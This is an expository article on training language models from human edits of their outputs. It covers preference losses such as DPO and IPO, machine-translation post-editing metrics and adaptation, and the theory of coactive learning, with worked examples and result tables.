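# Human edits and rewrites of model outputs as training signal

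## What does an edit record, and what can a model learn from it?

Learning from edits means training a language model on the changes people make to its output. People often correct that output before relying on it. Translators fix machine translations, clinicians revise drafted notes, office workers reword emails, and programmers edit suggested code. Each correction leaves two texts, the model's original and the version a person was willing to use.

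Researchers write the record of an edit as a triple (x, y, y′). The context x is the model's input, such as a prompt, a sentence to translate or the surrounding document. The draft y is the model's output, and y′ is the text after a person edited it. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) also counts untouched drafts as records, with y′ equal to y, and calls these empty edits.

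Suppose a user asks a writing assistant for a one-line email to a colleague, and the assistant drafts "Please send the report by Friday." The user changes this to "Could you send the report by Friday?" A second user gets the same draft and changes only "Friday" to "Thursday." We call the first edit the *polite rewrite* and the second the *date change*.

### Counting the changes

The usual measure of an edit's size is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Counting the full stop, the draft has seven tokens and the polite rewrite has eight.

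The calculation builds up from the beginnings of the two texts. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i tokens of the draft and the first j tokens of the edited version. Turning i tokens into nothing takes i deletions, so D(i, 0) = i, and likewise D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, for deleting a token of the draft;
- D(i, j−1) + 1, for inserting a token of the edited version;
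- D(i−1, j−1), plus 1 if the two tokens differ and plus 0 if they match.

For the polite rewrite the full grid looks like this, with the draft down the side and the edited version along the top.

| | (start) | Could | you | send | the | report | by | Friday | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Please | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
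| send | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| the | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| report | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| by | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Friday | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| . | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The bottom right cell gives the edit distance, 3. One way to make the change in three edits is to replace "Please" with "Could", insert "you", keep five tokens and replace the full stop with a question mark. Another is to insert "Could", replace "Please" with "you" and treat the rest the same way, so more than one list of operations can give the same minimum distance. The date change needs one substitution, so its distance is 1.

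Long texts collect more edits than short ones, so researchers usually divide by length. In their experiments, Misra and colleagues divide by the length of the draft, which gives 3/7 (0.43) for the polite rewrite and 1/7 (0.14) for the date change. Translation researchers divide by the length of the corrected text, which gives 3/8 for the polite rewrite. The edit count also depends on the tokeniser, since one that splits words into pieces can turn one changed word into several changed tokens.

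### Three readings of one record

Misra and colleagues find three kinds of feedback in the same triple, which machine learning research usually studies separately. The edited version y′ can be a target to imitate, the pair can show a preference for y′ over y, and the size of the change can be a quantity to minimize. Each kind of feedback has its own training method.

**The edited version as a target.** A language model first learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues in the same manner on a smaller set of chosen texts. Its loss, the number that training pushes down, is

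$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x, y'_1, \ldots, y'_{t-1}),$$

where π_θ is the model with its adjustable parameters θ, and each term is the probability that it gives to the next token of the edited version. With the polite rewrite, training raises the probability of opening with "Could", then of "you" after "Could", and so on through eight tokens. The draft plays no part. A colleague who had typed the same sentence from scratch would have supplied an identical lesson. With the date change, six of the seven tokens are ones that the model had just produced by itself, and nearly all of the new information sits in "Thursday".

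**The pair as a preference.** Fine-tuning works token by token towards one particular text. Preference training, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, works on whole responses. It also supplies a bad example along with the good one. The standard way to turn preferences into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a score r and sets the chance that a person prefers y′ to y at

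$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y')}}{e^{r(x,y')} + e^{r(x,y)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big).$$

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1 gives 0.73.

A reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs such a score. Its training loss is −log σ(r(x, y′) − r(x, y)), which falls as the score of the preferred text y′ rises relative to that of y. The polite rewrite would teach the model to score the question above the command in this context, and the date change would teach it to score Thursday above Friday.

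Treating every edit as a preference assumes that editors improve the text, and they usually do. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers asked people to improve existing summaries, then showed the before and after versions to other people who did not know which was which. These judges preferred the edited version 85.6% of the time on average. If every pair had the same Bradley–Terry score difference, that rate would imply a difference of about 1.8. In roughly one pair in seven, a preference label taken from the edit would have contradicted the judge's choice.

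Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update changes the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates what people want, the model can drift towards text that scores well but helps nobody. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, multiplied by a weight β. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established the sequence that much later work adopted. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on answers that people had written, trained a reward model on people's rankings of outputs, and then ran reinforcement learning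 against that reward model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, does without the separate reward model. For an edit its loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

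The symbol π_θ(y′ | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole edited version, and π_ref(y′ | x) is the probability from a frozen copy. Each fraction is how many times likelier a text has become since training began. The constant β plays the same part as in reinforcement learning, where a larger value keeps the model closer to the frozen copy. The formula comes from solving the penalised objective analytically. At the optimum, the reward of a text equals β times the logarithm of its fraction, plus a term that depends only on x. That term cancels because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two rewards.

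At the start the two models are the same, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training widens the gap between the two logarithms to 10, the loss falls to −log σ(1), or 0.31. The drop is the same whether "Could you send the report by Friday?" becomes more likely or "Please send the report by Friday." becomes less likely. In the date change, both texts begin "Please send the report by", so the probabilities of those five tokens cancel and the loss depends only on the day and the full stop after it. The polite rewrite differs from the draft starting at the first word, so nothing cancels.

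Ordinary preference data usually pairs two texts from the model, but Misra and colleagues point out that an edit record pairs the model's draft with a person's revision of it.

**The change as a cost.** The third reading keeps only the draft and a single number. Misra and colleagues fit a cost model that takes x and y and predicts how much correction will follow, and reinforcement learning can then train the model to write drafts with a low predicted cost. The polite rewrite is recorded as a cost of 3 for "Please send the report by Friday." in this context. The model can't tell from that number whether the problem was the tone, the date or the punctuation, so it has to find the better wording by trying alternatives. The date change has a third of the cost, although a wrong deadline could do more harm than a brisk tone.

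Each reading treats an empty edit differently. As a target, it trains the model to keep writing what it wrote. As a preference, it teaches the model nothing, because y′ equals y and the two halves of the DPO gradient cancel. As a cost, it is zero, the best possible result.

The readings also depend on the editor to different degrees. Imitation makes sense if y′ is good, whereas a preference requires only that y′ be better than y. If a user fixes the tone of an email but doesn't add a missing greeting, y′ is better than y but may not be good enough to imitate.

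### Who edits, and why

The meaning of an edit depends on the editor's goal, and edit records come from four groups with different reasons for editing.

Professional post-editors are translators who correct machine translation to a client's standard. If the source sentence was a plain request with a Friday deadline, a post-editor told to fix only errors would leave the example draft alone, because the polite rewrite would be outside the job.

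Paid annotators edit or compare texts because that is their assigned task. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors after a screening test to write example answers and rank model outputs. Written guidelines make annotators' work consistent, but annotators never have to use the text themselves, for example by sending it as an email. An annotator told to improve a sentence will also probably find something to change.

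Users of writing tools edit because they need the text. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) argues that most users have little practice writing prompts, so they find it easier to fix a nearly right draft than to prompt again. Misra and colleagues expect edits of reasonable quality because users have a stake in the result. That stake also gives users a reason to stop editing once the text is good enough. Clinicians correct drafted notes because they need the text too. For *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023) collected corrections that doctors and scribes made during their ordinary work, and deliberately gave them no instructions that might have made the data tidier.

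A developer may accept a code suggestion, then rewrite it an hour later because a test fails or delete it because the plan changed. Records of code suggestions therefore often consist of acceptance (whether the developer took the suggestion) and persistence (whether it is still there some time later).

### More than a choice between two outputs

Like a choice between two emails, a person's edit to an email shows which version is better, but it also shows where the fault was and how to fix it.

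*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) formalizes this difference for agents whose behaviour is a trajectory. The paper models every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the probability of an option grows exponentially with its reward. A comparison has two options, while a correction has every change the person could have made, so the change they made counts as at least as good as all the others. In text, a choice between two sentences conveys at most one bit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 350,000 ways to replace one token in a seven-token draft, so choosing one of them could convey up to 18 bits.

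That figure is an upper bound, because an editor doesn't consider 350,000 sentences before typing "Thursday". Other work on reward learning makes weaker claims about what a correction shows. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats it as a localised comparison, in which the improved trajectory is preferred to the original. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes it as the original plus a difference, which at least preserves the location of the change. How much an edit reveals depends on how many alternatives the editor considered. An editor who changed the first thing that bothered them has given little evidence about the sentences they never considered.

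Yao and colleagues use the location of each edit directly. They align the draft with the edited version and mark each token as kept, deleted, inserted or substituted. The polite rewrite keeps "send the report by Friday", removes "Please" and the full stop, and adds "Could", "you" and the question mark. Training then lowers the probability of what the editor removed and raises the probability of what the editor kept or added. Yao and colleagues argue that this is more informative than one score for the whole text. It can also penalize tokens that were not mistakes. The full stop was correct after "Please send the report by Friday" and was removed only because the sentence became a question.

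Grouping changes by purpose deals with that case. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) breaks each revision of a clinical note into atomic edits, the smallest changes that stem from a single intention. The polite rewrite is one edit by that definition, although it takes three operations.

An edit doesn't record the user's intention. A user who rewrites a request as a question may want every request phrased that way, or may only be careful with this one colleague. Gao and colleagues call this unstated wish a latent preference and stress that it can change with the context, as when someone writes informally to family and formally at work. Jeong and colleagues likewise separate personal edits, which reflect one clinician's habits, from global ones that would suit clinicians in general.

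Sometimes the record doesn't contain the reason for an edit. If x mentions a meeting on Friday morning at which the report is due, the date change teaches the model to read its input more carefully. If the user remembered the meeting and x doesn't mention it, nothing in x supports "Thursday", and imitating the edit teaches the model to make up dates. Such edits are common in real logs. From 30,000 patient encounters recorded by a commercial note-taking product, Jeong and colleagues estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input did not support. They then tested the effect of training on such edits for hospital discharge summaries, using edits that a language model had simulated from the clinicians' own summaries. Fine-tuning on the raw edited texts brought the output closer to what clinicians had written but also added unsupported content. When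 they first removed the unsupported and the personal edits, the model kept much of the gain and stayed largely faithful to its input.

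## What has machine translation learned from the people who correct it?

Translators were correcting machine output long before people used chatbots to write. *Learning from Post-Editing* (Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie, 2014) mentions researchers who used such corrections in 1988 to repair a translation system's errors. In this field, x is a source sentence, y is the system's translation, and y′ is the post-editor's corrected version. Researchers use the corrections both to score translation systems and to train them.

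### Scoring a system by its corrections

A translation can put the right phrase in the wrong place, and plain edit distance then counts every word of that phrase as an error. Translation edit rate (TER) adds a fourth operation, the shift, which moves a run of neighbouring words to another position. Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006), in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*, define it as

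$$\text{TER} = \frac{\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{substitutions} + \text{shifts}}{\text{average number of words in the reference translations}}.$$

A reference translation is one that a person wrote without seeing the system's output. TER counts a shift, which moves a phrase, as one edit, however long the phrase and however far it moves. If there are several references, TER counts the edits to the closest one.

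Snover and colleagues give this example. The reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", which has 13 words. The system wrote "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Four edits turn the system's sentence into the reference:

1. shift "this week" to the place after "denied";
2. replace "the" with "Saudi";
3. replace "Saudis" with "Arabia";
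4. insert "American".

The TER is 4/13, or 31%. Without shifts, the shortest correction replaces each of the first five words and inserts "American", for six edits, or 46%. Finding the best set of shifts takes too much computation, so the program uses a greedy search. It repeatedly makes the shift that most reduces the ordinary edit distance until no shift helps, then computes the remaining distance.

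Even 31% is harsh for a fluent sentence that lacks one word. "The Saudis" is a fair way to say "Saudi Arabia", and TER counts it as two errors only because the reference uses other words. To avoid this, human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) uses an editor, who changes the system's output until it is fluent and means the same as the references. The program then counts the edits between the output and this edited version. If the editor only inserted "American", the rate would fall to 1/13, or 8%. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of the independent references, not the corrected text, because editors could otherwise have lowered the rate by writing long corrections.

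To test the measure, Snover and colleagues took 100 Arabic sentences from a 2004 evaluation, along with the English translations produced by one of its weaker systems and one of its best. Four native English speakers edited the translations, two to a sentence. They worked from four reference translations, so they did not need to know Arabic, and they were trained to make as few edits as possible. Other annotators then fixed small slips. The average error rate was 49.6% under TER with four references and 33.5% under HTER, so about a third of the edits that TER counted were for differences in wording that the editors left alone.

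The researchers then compared each measure with the average of two people's ratings for fluency and accuracy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measure and the ratings rise and fall together perfectly. BLEU and METEOR, two other automatic scores, count the words and phrases that a translation shares with the references.

| Measure | Compared with | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
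| BLEU | four independent references | 0.391 |
| TER | four independent references | 0.539 |
| METEOR | four independent references | 0.550 |
| BLEU | one edited version | 0.579 |
| METEOR | one edited version | 0.602 |
| HTER | one edited version | 0.630 |

The two raters' scores correlated with each other at only 0.478, while HTER correlated more strongly with each of them (0.506 and 0.575). Snover and colleagues concluded that the better way to get human judgement of a translation is to have people correct it and count the errors, because ratings are noisier. HTER is also easy to explain to outsiders as the amount of work needed to fix the text. The US defence research programme GALE chose it for its 2006 translation evaluations. *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006) describes two trials that the US standards institute NIST ran beforehand to find out how far editors agreed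 and to settle the procedure.

The evidence covers 200 translated sentences from two systems and one language pair, and the results depended on the editors. Their average HTER ranged from 29.9% to 36.4%, and in an earlier pilot more experienced editors had cut TER by half instead of a third. Each sentence took three to seven minutes, too long for developers to use the method daily. Snover and colleagues warn that editors without coaching take the easiest route, such as pasting in one of the references, and their scores then don't measure how few changes the output needed. Translators working for clients have no reason to keep the number of edits low, so an edit rate from ordinary work is a rougher measure than one from a coached editor. HTER also doesn't record how long any edit took.

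### Updating the translator after each correction

HTER measures only how much a translator changed, but a system can also learn from the changes themselves. In 2014, corrected sentences often took weeks or months to reach the training data, so a translator could meet the same mistake on every page in the meantime. Denkowski and colleagues built a system that learned from each corrected sentence before it translated the next.

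Their system was statistical, the kind used before neural networks. It had a table of phrases with their likely translations, a language model that scored how natural the output sounded, and a set of weights that set how much each factor counted. After each corrected sentence, the system adjusted the weights, added the new phrase pairs to the table, and added the corrected text to the language model.

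The table update is simple arithmetic. For a source phrase f and a translation e, the system estimates

$$p(e \mid f) = \frac{C_S(f,e) + C_L(f,e)}{|S| + |L|},$$

where S is a sample of the places where f occurs in the original training data, L is every place where it occurs in the corrected sentences so far, and C counts how often f became e in each. Suppose S holds 100 occurrences, 20 of them with a certain translation, and the post-editor has since chosen that translation five times out of five. The estimate rises from 0.20 to 25/105, or 0.24. That is a small change for such a consistent choice, so the system also flags every phrase pair that a correction supports, and the flag has a weight of its own. A phrase that is missing from the original data needs only one correction. In a Spanish talk, the unadapted system left "Zona Cero" in Spanish, and the adapted one wrote "Ground Zero".

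A method called MIRA (margin-infused relaxed algorithm) updates the weights. From the system's best candidate translations, it picks two that the system rates highly, one close to the human translation and one far from it. It then adjusts the weights to favour the close one over the distant one. This resembles later preference training, except that both texts come from the system and the human translation is used only to decide which is better.

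Experiments with live translators are expensive, so Denkowski and colleagues simulated them by feeding existing human translations to the system one by one, as if a post-editor had just produced them. On one set of Spanish talks translated into English, the three updates together raised the BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 100, from 32.7 to 35.2. Separately, they added 1.5, 0.3 and 0.4 points. On news, which was closer to the original training data, the score rose only from 28.0 to 28.8.

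A person who translates from scratch writes something much further from the machine's draft than a post-editor would. To get closer to real post-editing, Denkowski and colleagues used 1,832 English–Spanish news sentences for which translators had post-edited the output of a similar system, half for tuning and half for testing. Adaptation raised BLEU from 43.0 to 44.3 when measured against the post-edits, and from 23.3 to 23.9 when measured against independent translations of the same sentences. They took the larger gain as strong evidence that the method would help in real post-editing. Even before adaptation, though, the system scored almost twice as high against the post-edits as against the independent translations, which shows that much of a machine's wording survives an edit.

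A neural network has no phrase table to which a correction could be added, so Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, fine-tuned the network in small steps as corrections arrived. They report significant improvements over a fixed model for two language pairs. Karimova, Simianer and Riezler (2017), in *A User-Study on Online Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation to Human Post-Edits*, object that this work, too, simulated the interaction using corrections people had made in advance, and that the live studies had all used older phrase-based systems. In their study, translators worked with a neural system that learned as they went. Two translators edited each document, one with adaptation and one without, so nobody saw the same text twice. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, cite this study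 among those that show the potential of human corrections to improve machine translation.

### Training a second model to make the corrections

Corrections can also train a separate model that repairs the translator's output. Chatterjee, Gebremelak and colleagues describe this method, automatic post-editing, as learning from correction examples to fix the errors that a translation system keeps making. Ordinary fine-tuning on corrections teaches a model to produce y′ from x, while an automatic post-editor learns to produce y′ from the draft y, usually with x as well. If a translation system always gets a product name wrong and people always fix it, the training pairs repeatedly show the wrong name changed to the right one. The post-editor also needs no access to the inside of the translation system, so a company can use it with a translator that it buys and can't retrain.

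Machine translation errors are specific to one system and one kind of text. Chatterjee and colleagues note that laboratory tests train and test a corrector on similar material, whereas real translation work brings a stream of texts from changing subjects and genres. Negri, Turchi and colleagues (2018), in *Online Neural Automatic Post-editing for Neural Machine Translation*, therefore built a neural corrector that keeps learning as corrections arrive. They tested it on English–Italian translations of increasing quality, from general systems to specialised and adaptive ones, to see when a corrector stops being useful.

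Automatic post-editing must stop helping once drafts are good enough, because better drafts leave fewer errors to repair and needless changes to correct sentences can only do harm. Draft quality differs widely between two datasets from the post-editing competitions run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) reports that, measured against the post-edits, drafts had a TER of 36.4% in the 2020 English–German test set and 17.4% in the 2019 English–Russian set. The Russian sentences came from Microsoft's own translation of its Office products, and human editors had left most of the drafts in the training data unchanged, so a corrector trained on them mainly has to learn when to leave a draft alone.

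### Marking errors instead of correcting them

Full correction is slow, and some of the work may be unnecessary for training. Kreutzer and colleagues compared it with a quicker task, highlighting only the wrong words. They recruited ten German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, and gave each 300 machine-translated sentences from English TED talks. Each participant corrected 100 sentences, marked errors in another 100, and chose between the two tasks for the remaining 100.

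*Correct Me If You Can* found that correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking its errors, and required 0.6 keystrokes and clicks per character, compared with 0.03 for marking. The paper's conclusion describes the saving as "several orders of magnitude", which is far more than these measurements support.

Participants also left 26% of sentences unmarked when marking errors but only 0.3% unchanged when correcting the same drafts, and they corrected more than twice as many words as they marked. Some of the difference comes from the task, because nobody can highlight a missing word or a wrong word order. Kreutzer and colleagues show with examples that much of it comes from over-editing, the rewriting of sentences that were already adequate and fluent. In other places participants edited too little. The system translated the software name "cadnano" as "Caboano", and the correction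 kept the mistake because the sentence around it read well. This influence of the draft on its editor is called anchoring. Participants agreed less about which parts of a sentence to mark than about which to correct (0.20 against 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

The marks give every token of the draft a weight δ, and the training loss is

$$L_{\text{mark}} = -\sum_t \delta_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

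With δ = 0.5 for unmarked tokens and −0.5 for marked ones, training makes the good parts of the draft more likely and the bad parts less likely. Giving marked tokens a weight of 0, so that training skips them, worked slightly worse. For corrections, the model was trained with ordinary SFT on y′. Each method had a little over 1,000 sentences, and the researchers scored the results against independent translations. Lower is better for TER, and higher is better for the other two metrics.

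| Training data | TER | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (the starting model) | 58.6 | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| all corrections | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| one fifth of the corrections | 57.9 | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| all markings | 57.4 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| random markings | 58.1 | 24.1 | 43.5 |

Training on markings and training on corrections improved the model almost equally. One fifth of the corrections took about as much effort as all the markings and improved TER and BLEU less. Marking was the better use of the annotators' time once they had spent about five and a half hours in total. Corrections did slightly better on human preference, which the automatic scores don't measure. Three bilingual raters judged 49% of the translations from the correction-trained model better than the starting model's, against 43% for the marking-trained model.

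All the gains were small, and random markings produced about 40% of the TER gain, so part of the benefit came from further training on text from the new subject. Kreutzer and colleagues also replaced the detailed feedback with a single weight per sentence, based on the share of words that people had marked or changed. This did not reduce the gain from corrections and only slightly reduced the gain from markings. With 1,000 sentences, information about exactly where the errors were added little.

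### A correction as a preference

Except for automatic post-editing, all these training methods either treat the correction as one more reference translation or don't use it. Berger and colleagues say that translation companies typically publish the post-edit and throw the draft away, losing the evidence of what was wrong with it. They propose keeping both texts as a preference pair.

Preferences between translations are hard to collect by asking people to compare two finished texts. One translation may be more fluent and the other more faithful or closer to the client's terminology, and an earlier study that Berger and colleagues cite found that people compare two translations less reliably than they rate a single one on a five-point scale. In post-editing, the editor first decides that a draft needs to be better and then writes a version meant to be better, so Berger and colleagues call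 the result a preference by construction. This argument relies on the editor's intention, which doesn't guarantee an improvement, as the blind judgements of edited summaries showed. Over-editing can also produce a translation that is merely different from the draft.

DPO has a weakness with such pairs. Since the edited version wins every time that the pair appears in training, nothing in the preference itself tells the model to stop widening the gap between the two texts. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets a target for the gap instead:

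$$L_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Berger and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the target gap 5. The loss is 25 at the start of training, when the gap is 0. It falls to 0 at a gap of 5, where the edited version has become about 148 times likelier relative to the draft than it was at the start. At a gap of 10 the loss is 25 again, whereas the DPO loss would still be falling.

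Neither loss requires the edited version to become likely in absolute terms. If both texts are improbable, the model can put them in the right order and still write something else. The second objective that Berger and colleagues tried, dCPO, therefore adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

$$L_{\text{dCPO}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x) + L_{\text{IPO}}.$$

The "d" in the name stands for the deterministic preferences that post-edits supply, and the rest stands for contrastive preference optimisation, an earlier method of the same form built on DPO. The added term also lets the model learn from empty edits, which a preference loss alone cannot use.

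The experiments used triples of source, draft and post-edit from the two WMT datasets, 7,000 for English–German and 9,290 for English–Russian. Post-editors had left 6.4% of the German drafts and 56.7% of the Russian drafts unedited, so the Russian data contained only about 4,000 real preference pairs. Berger and colleagues started with Tower-Base, a multilingual language model without instruction training. They trained it with SFT alone, with each preference loss alone, and with SFT followed by each preference loss. They scored the translations with a smaller (XL) and a larger (XXL) version of XCOMET, a neural model that estimates translation quality from the source and the translation, with higher scores indicating better quality.

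| Text or model | German, XL | German, XXL | Russian, XL | Russian, XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original drafts | 92.78 | 94.47 | 93.07 | 91.35 |
| human post-edits | 95.55 | 97.01 | 95.29 | 93.78 |
| Tower-Base | 94.33 | 94.75 | 85.50 | 65.07 |
| SFT | 95.63 | 97.01 | 95.29 | 93.55 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 97.18 | 89.65 | 72.90 |
| dCPO | 95.67 | 97.51 | 95.55 | 93.73 |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 97.48 | 95.62 | 94.40 |
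| SFT, then dCPO | 95.91 | 97.57 | 95.85 | 94.76 |

SFT brought the model up to the level of the post-edits, and preference training after SFT took it slightly beyond. The Russian column shows why the order matters. Before training, Tower-Base often ignored the source text and translated the instructions it was given into Russian. IPO alone taught it to rank two Russian sentences but hardly taught it to translate. IPO alone matched SFT for German, which the model could already translate.

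The probabilities the models gave to the texts explain part of this. SFT on the German post-edits also made the original drafts more likely, although the model never trained on them, because a draft and its post-edit share most of their words. On Russian, the drafts gained even more than the post-edits. Preference training widened the gap between the two probabilities. Tower-Base gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft in 57.8% of German test pairs. That share rose to 61.7% after SFT and to 69.9% after SFT and IPO.

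How much all this improves translations is less certain. On the XXL scores, preference training after SFT added at most 0.6 points for German and 1.2 for Russian, while human editing had raised the drafts' scores by about 2.5. Training stopped when the XL score stopped improving, so the other scores are a fairer test. MetricX, another neural measure, also ranked the combined methods above SFT alone. But no people rated the translations, and scores that count matching words fell after preference training. Berger and colleagues saw no visible loss of quality, so they chose the neural measures. Those measures also rank the best models above the professional post-edits, which might reflect better translations or a bias toward machine-like text.

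### Corrections of yesterday's system

Berger and colleagues trained a 2024 model on corrections of drafts that other systems had written in 2019 and 2020. Translation companies face the same mismatch between old corrections and a new model whenever they change models. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem from inside Amazon's translation services, which handle millions of text segments a month and can't pay for a new round of post-editing with each upgrade. As a result, nearly all their corrections are of output from older, weaker systems.

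The current model, a language model with 120 billion parameters, often produces better translations than the post-edits, because the post-edits keep much of the old system's vocabulary and sentence structure. SFT on them can therefore make the model worse in some respects. The post-edits still show faults that the new model shares, such as wording too formal for the company's style guide. Dhaipule and colleagues have developed a training objective that lets a model learn from the contrast between draft and correction without imitating either.

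## Can a model learn the best answer if people only make its answers a little better?

Coactive learning is a theory of how well a system can learn from corrections that are better than its drafts but not necessarily good. Shivaswamy and Joachims proposed it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) for search engines, film recommendations and machine translation. The system proposes an answer, the user returns a somewhat better one, and this repeats many times. Nobody gives a score or identifies the best answer, but the system's proposals can still approach it if the user's corrections meet certain conditions.

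### Measuring how far a draft falls short

In round t the system receives a context x_t and shows a draft y_t, and the user returns the edited version y′_t. Every text has a utility U(x, y), a number for how much it is worth to the user, which the system never sees. Let y*_t be the text with the highest utility for that context. The regret of a round is the gap between that text and the draft, and the system should keep the average gap small:

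$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\big).$$

How fast the average can fall depends on how much the edits improve the drafts. Shivaswamy and Joachims call feedback α-informative if

$$U(x_t, y'_t) - U(x_t, y_t) \ge \alpha\,\big(U(x_t, y^*_t) - U(x_t, y_t)\big) - \xi_t.$$

The left side is the improvement the user made. The number α, above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of the gap an edit should close, and the slack ξ_t covers any shortfall.

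Suppose a user gives a text 2 points for phrasing a request as a question and 1 point for including a greeting. The draft "Please send the report by Friday." scores 0, and the best text, "Hi Ana, could you send the report by Friday?", scores 3. If the user rephrases the draft as a question but adds no greeting, it scores 2, which closes two thirds of the gap. With α = 0.5, the definition requires an improvement of 1.5, so this edit needs no slack. Leaving the draft unchanged would need a slack of 1.5, and an edit that lowered its score by 1 would need 2.5.

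With enough slack, any feedback fits the definition, so it matters how much slack real users need. Shivaswamy and Joachims looked at a study in which 16 students answered ten questions with Google. They treated clicks as edits, moving every result a student had clicked to the top of the list. Five other people ranked the results, and by their rankings the new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing, so the list didn't change. The clicks also tended to improve the list for students who had received the results in reverse order.

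### The preference perceptron

The simplest learning method assumes that utility is linear, U(x, y) = w*·φ(x, y). Here φ(x, y) is a list of measurable features of the text in its context, and w* is a list of weights, one per feature, that the system doesn't know. In the email example the two features are "phrased as a question" and "has a greeting", each 1 or 0, and w* = (2, 1). The preference perceptron keeps its own weights w and works as follows:

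1. Start with every weight at 0.
2. For each context, show the text with the highest score w·φ(x, y).
3. Receive the edited version y′.
4. Add φ(x, y′) − φ(x, y) to w.

At first all texts tie, so suppose the system shows the plain draft. The user rewrites it politely, and w becomes (1, 0). The next context calls for a thank-you note. The system drafts "Thanks for the slides.", the user adds "Hi Ben," in front, and w becomes (1, 1). At the next request, the system proposes a question with a greeting, a combination the user has never written. The learned weights still differ from (2, 1), but the same text scores highest under both.

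If no feature list φ(x, y) is longer than R, Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that

$$\text{REG}_T \le \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{2R\,\lVert w^*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}},$$

where ‖w*‖ is the length of the hidden weight vector.

In the proof, the system always shows the text that scores highest under its weights w, so the vector that an edit adds to w has a zero or negative product with w. The squared length of w therefore grows by at most (2R)² in a round, and after T rounds w is at most 2R√T long. The product w·w* grows in each round by exactly the user's improvement, U(x, y′) − U(x, y). Since a product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), the improvements add up to at most 2R‖w*‖√T. Each edit closes at least a fraction α of the gap, apart from slack, so the gaps add up to at most 1/α times the sum of the improvements and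 the slack. Dividing by T gives the bound.

If R and ‖w*‖ are 1 and there is no slack, the average regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 2/(0.1 × 100) = 0.2 when edits close at least a tenth of the gap (α = 0.1), and at most 0.04 when they close at least half. Utilities run from −1 to 1 in this case, so the largest possible gap is 2. With α = 0.1, the bound is therefore uninformative for the first 100 rounds and takes 250,000 rounds to fall to 0.04. The method doesn't use α, so nobody has to estimate it.

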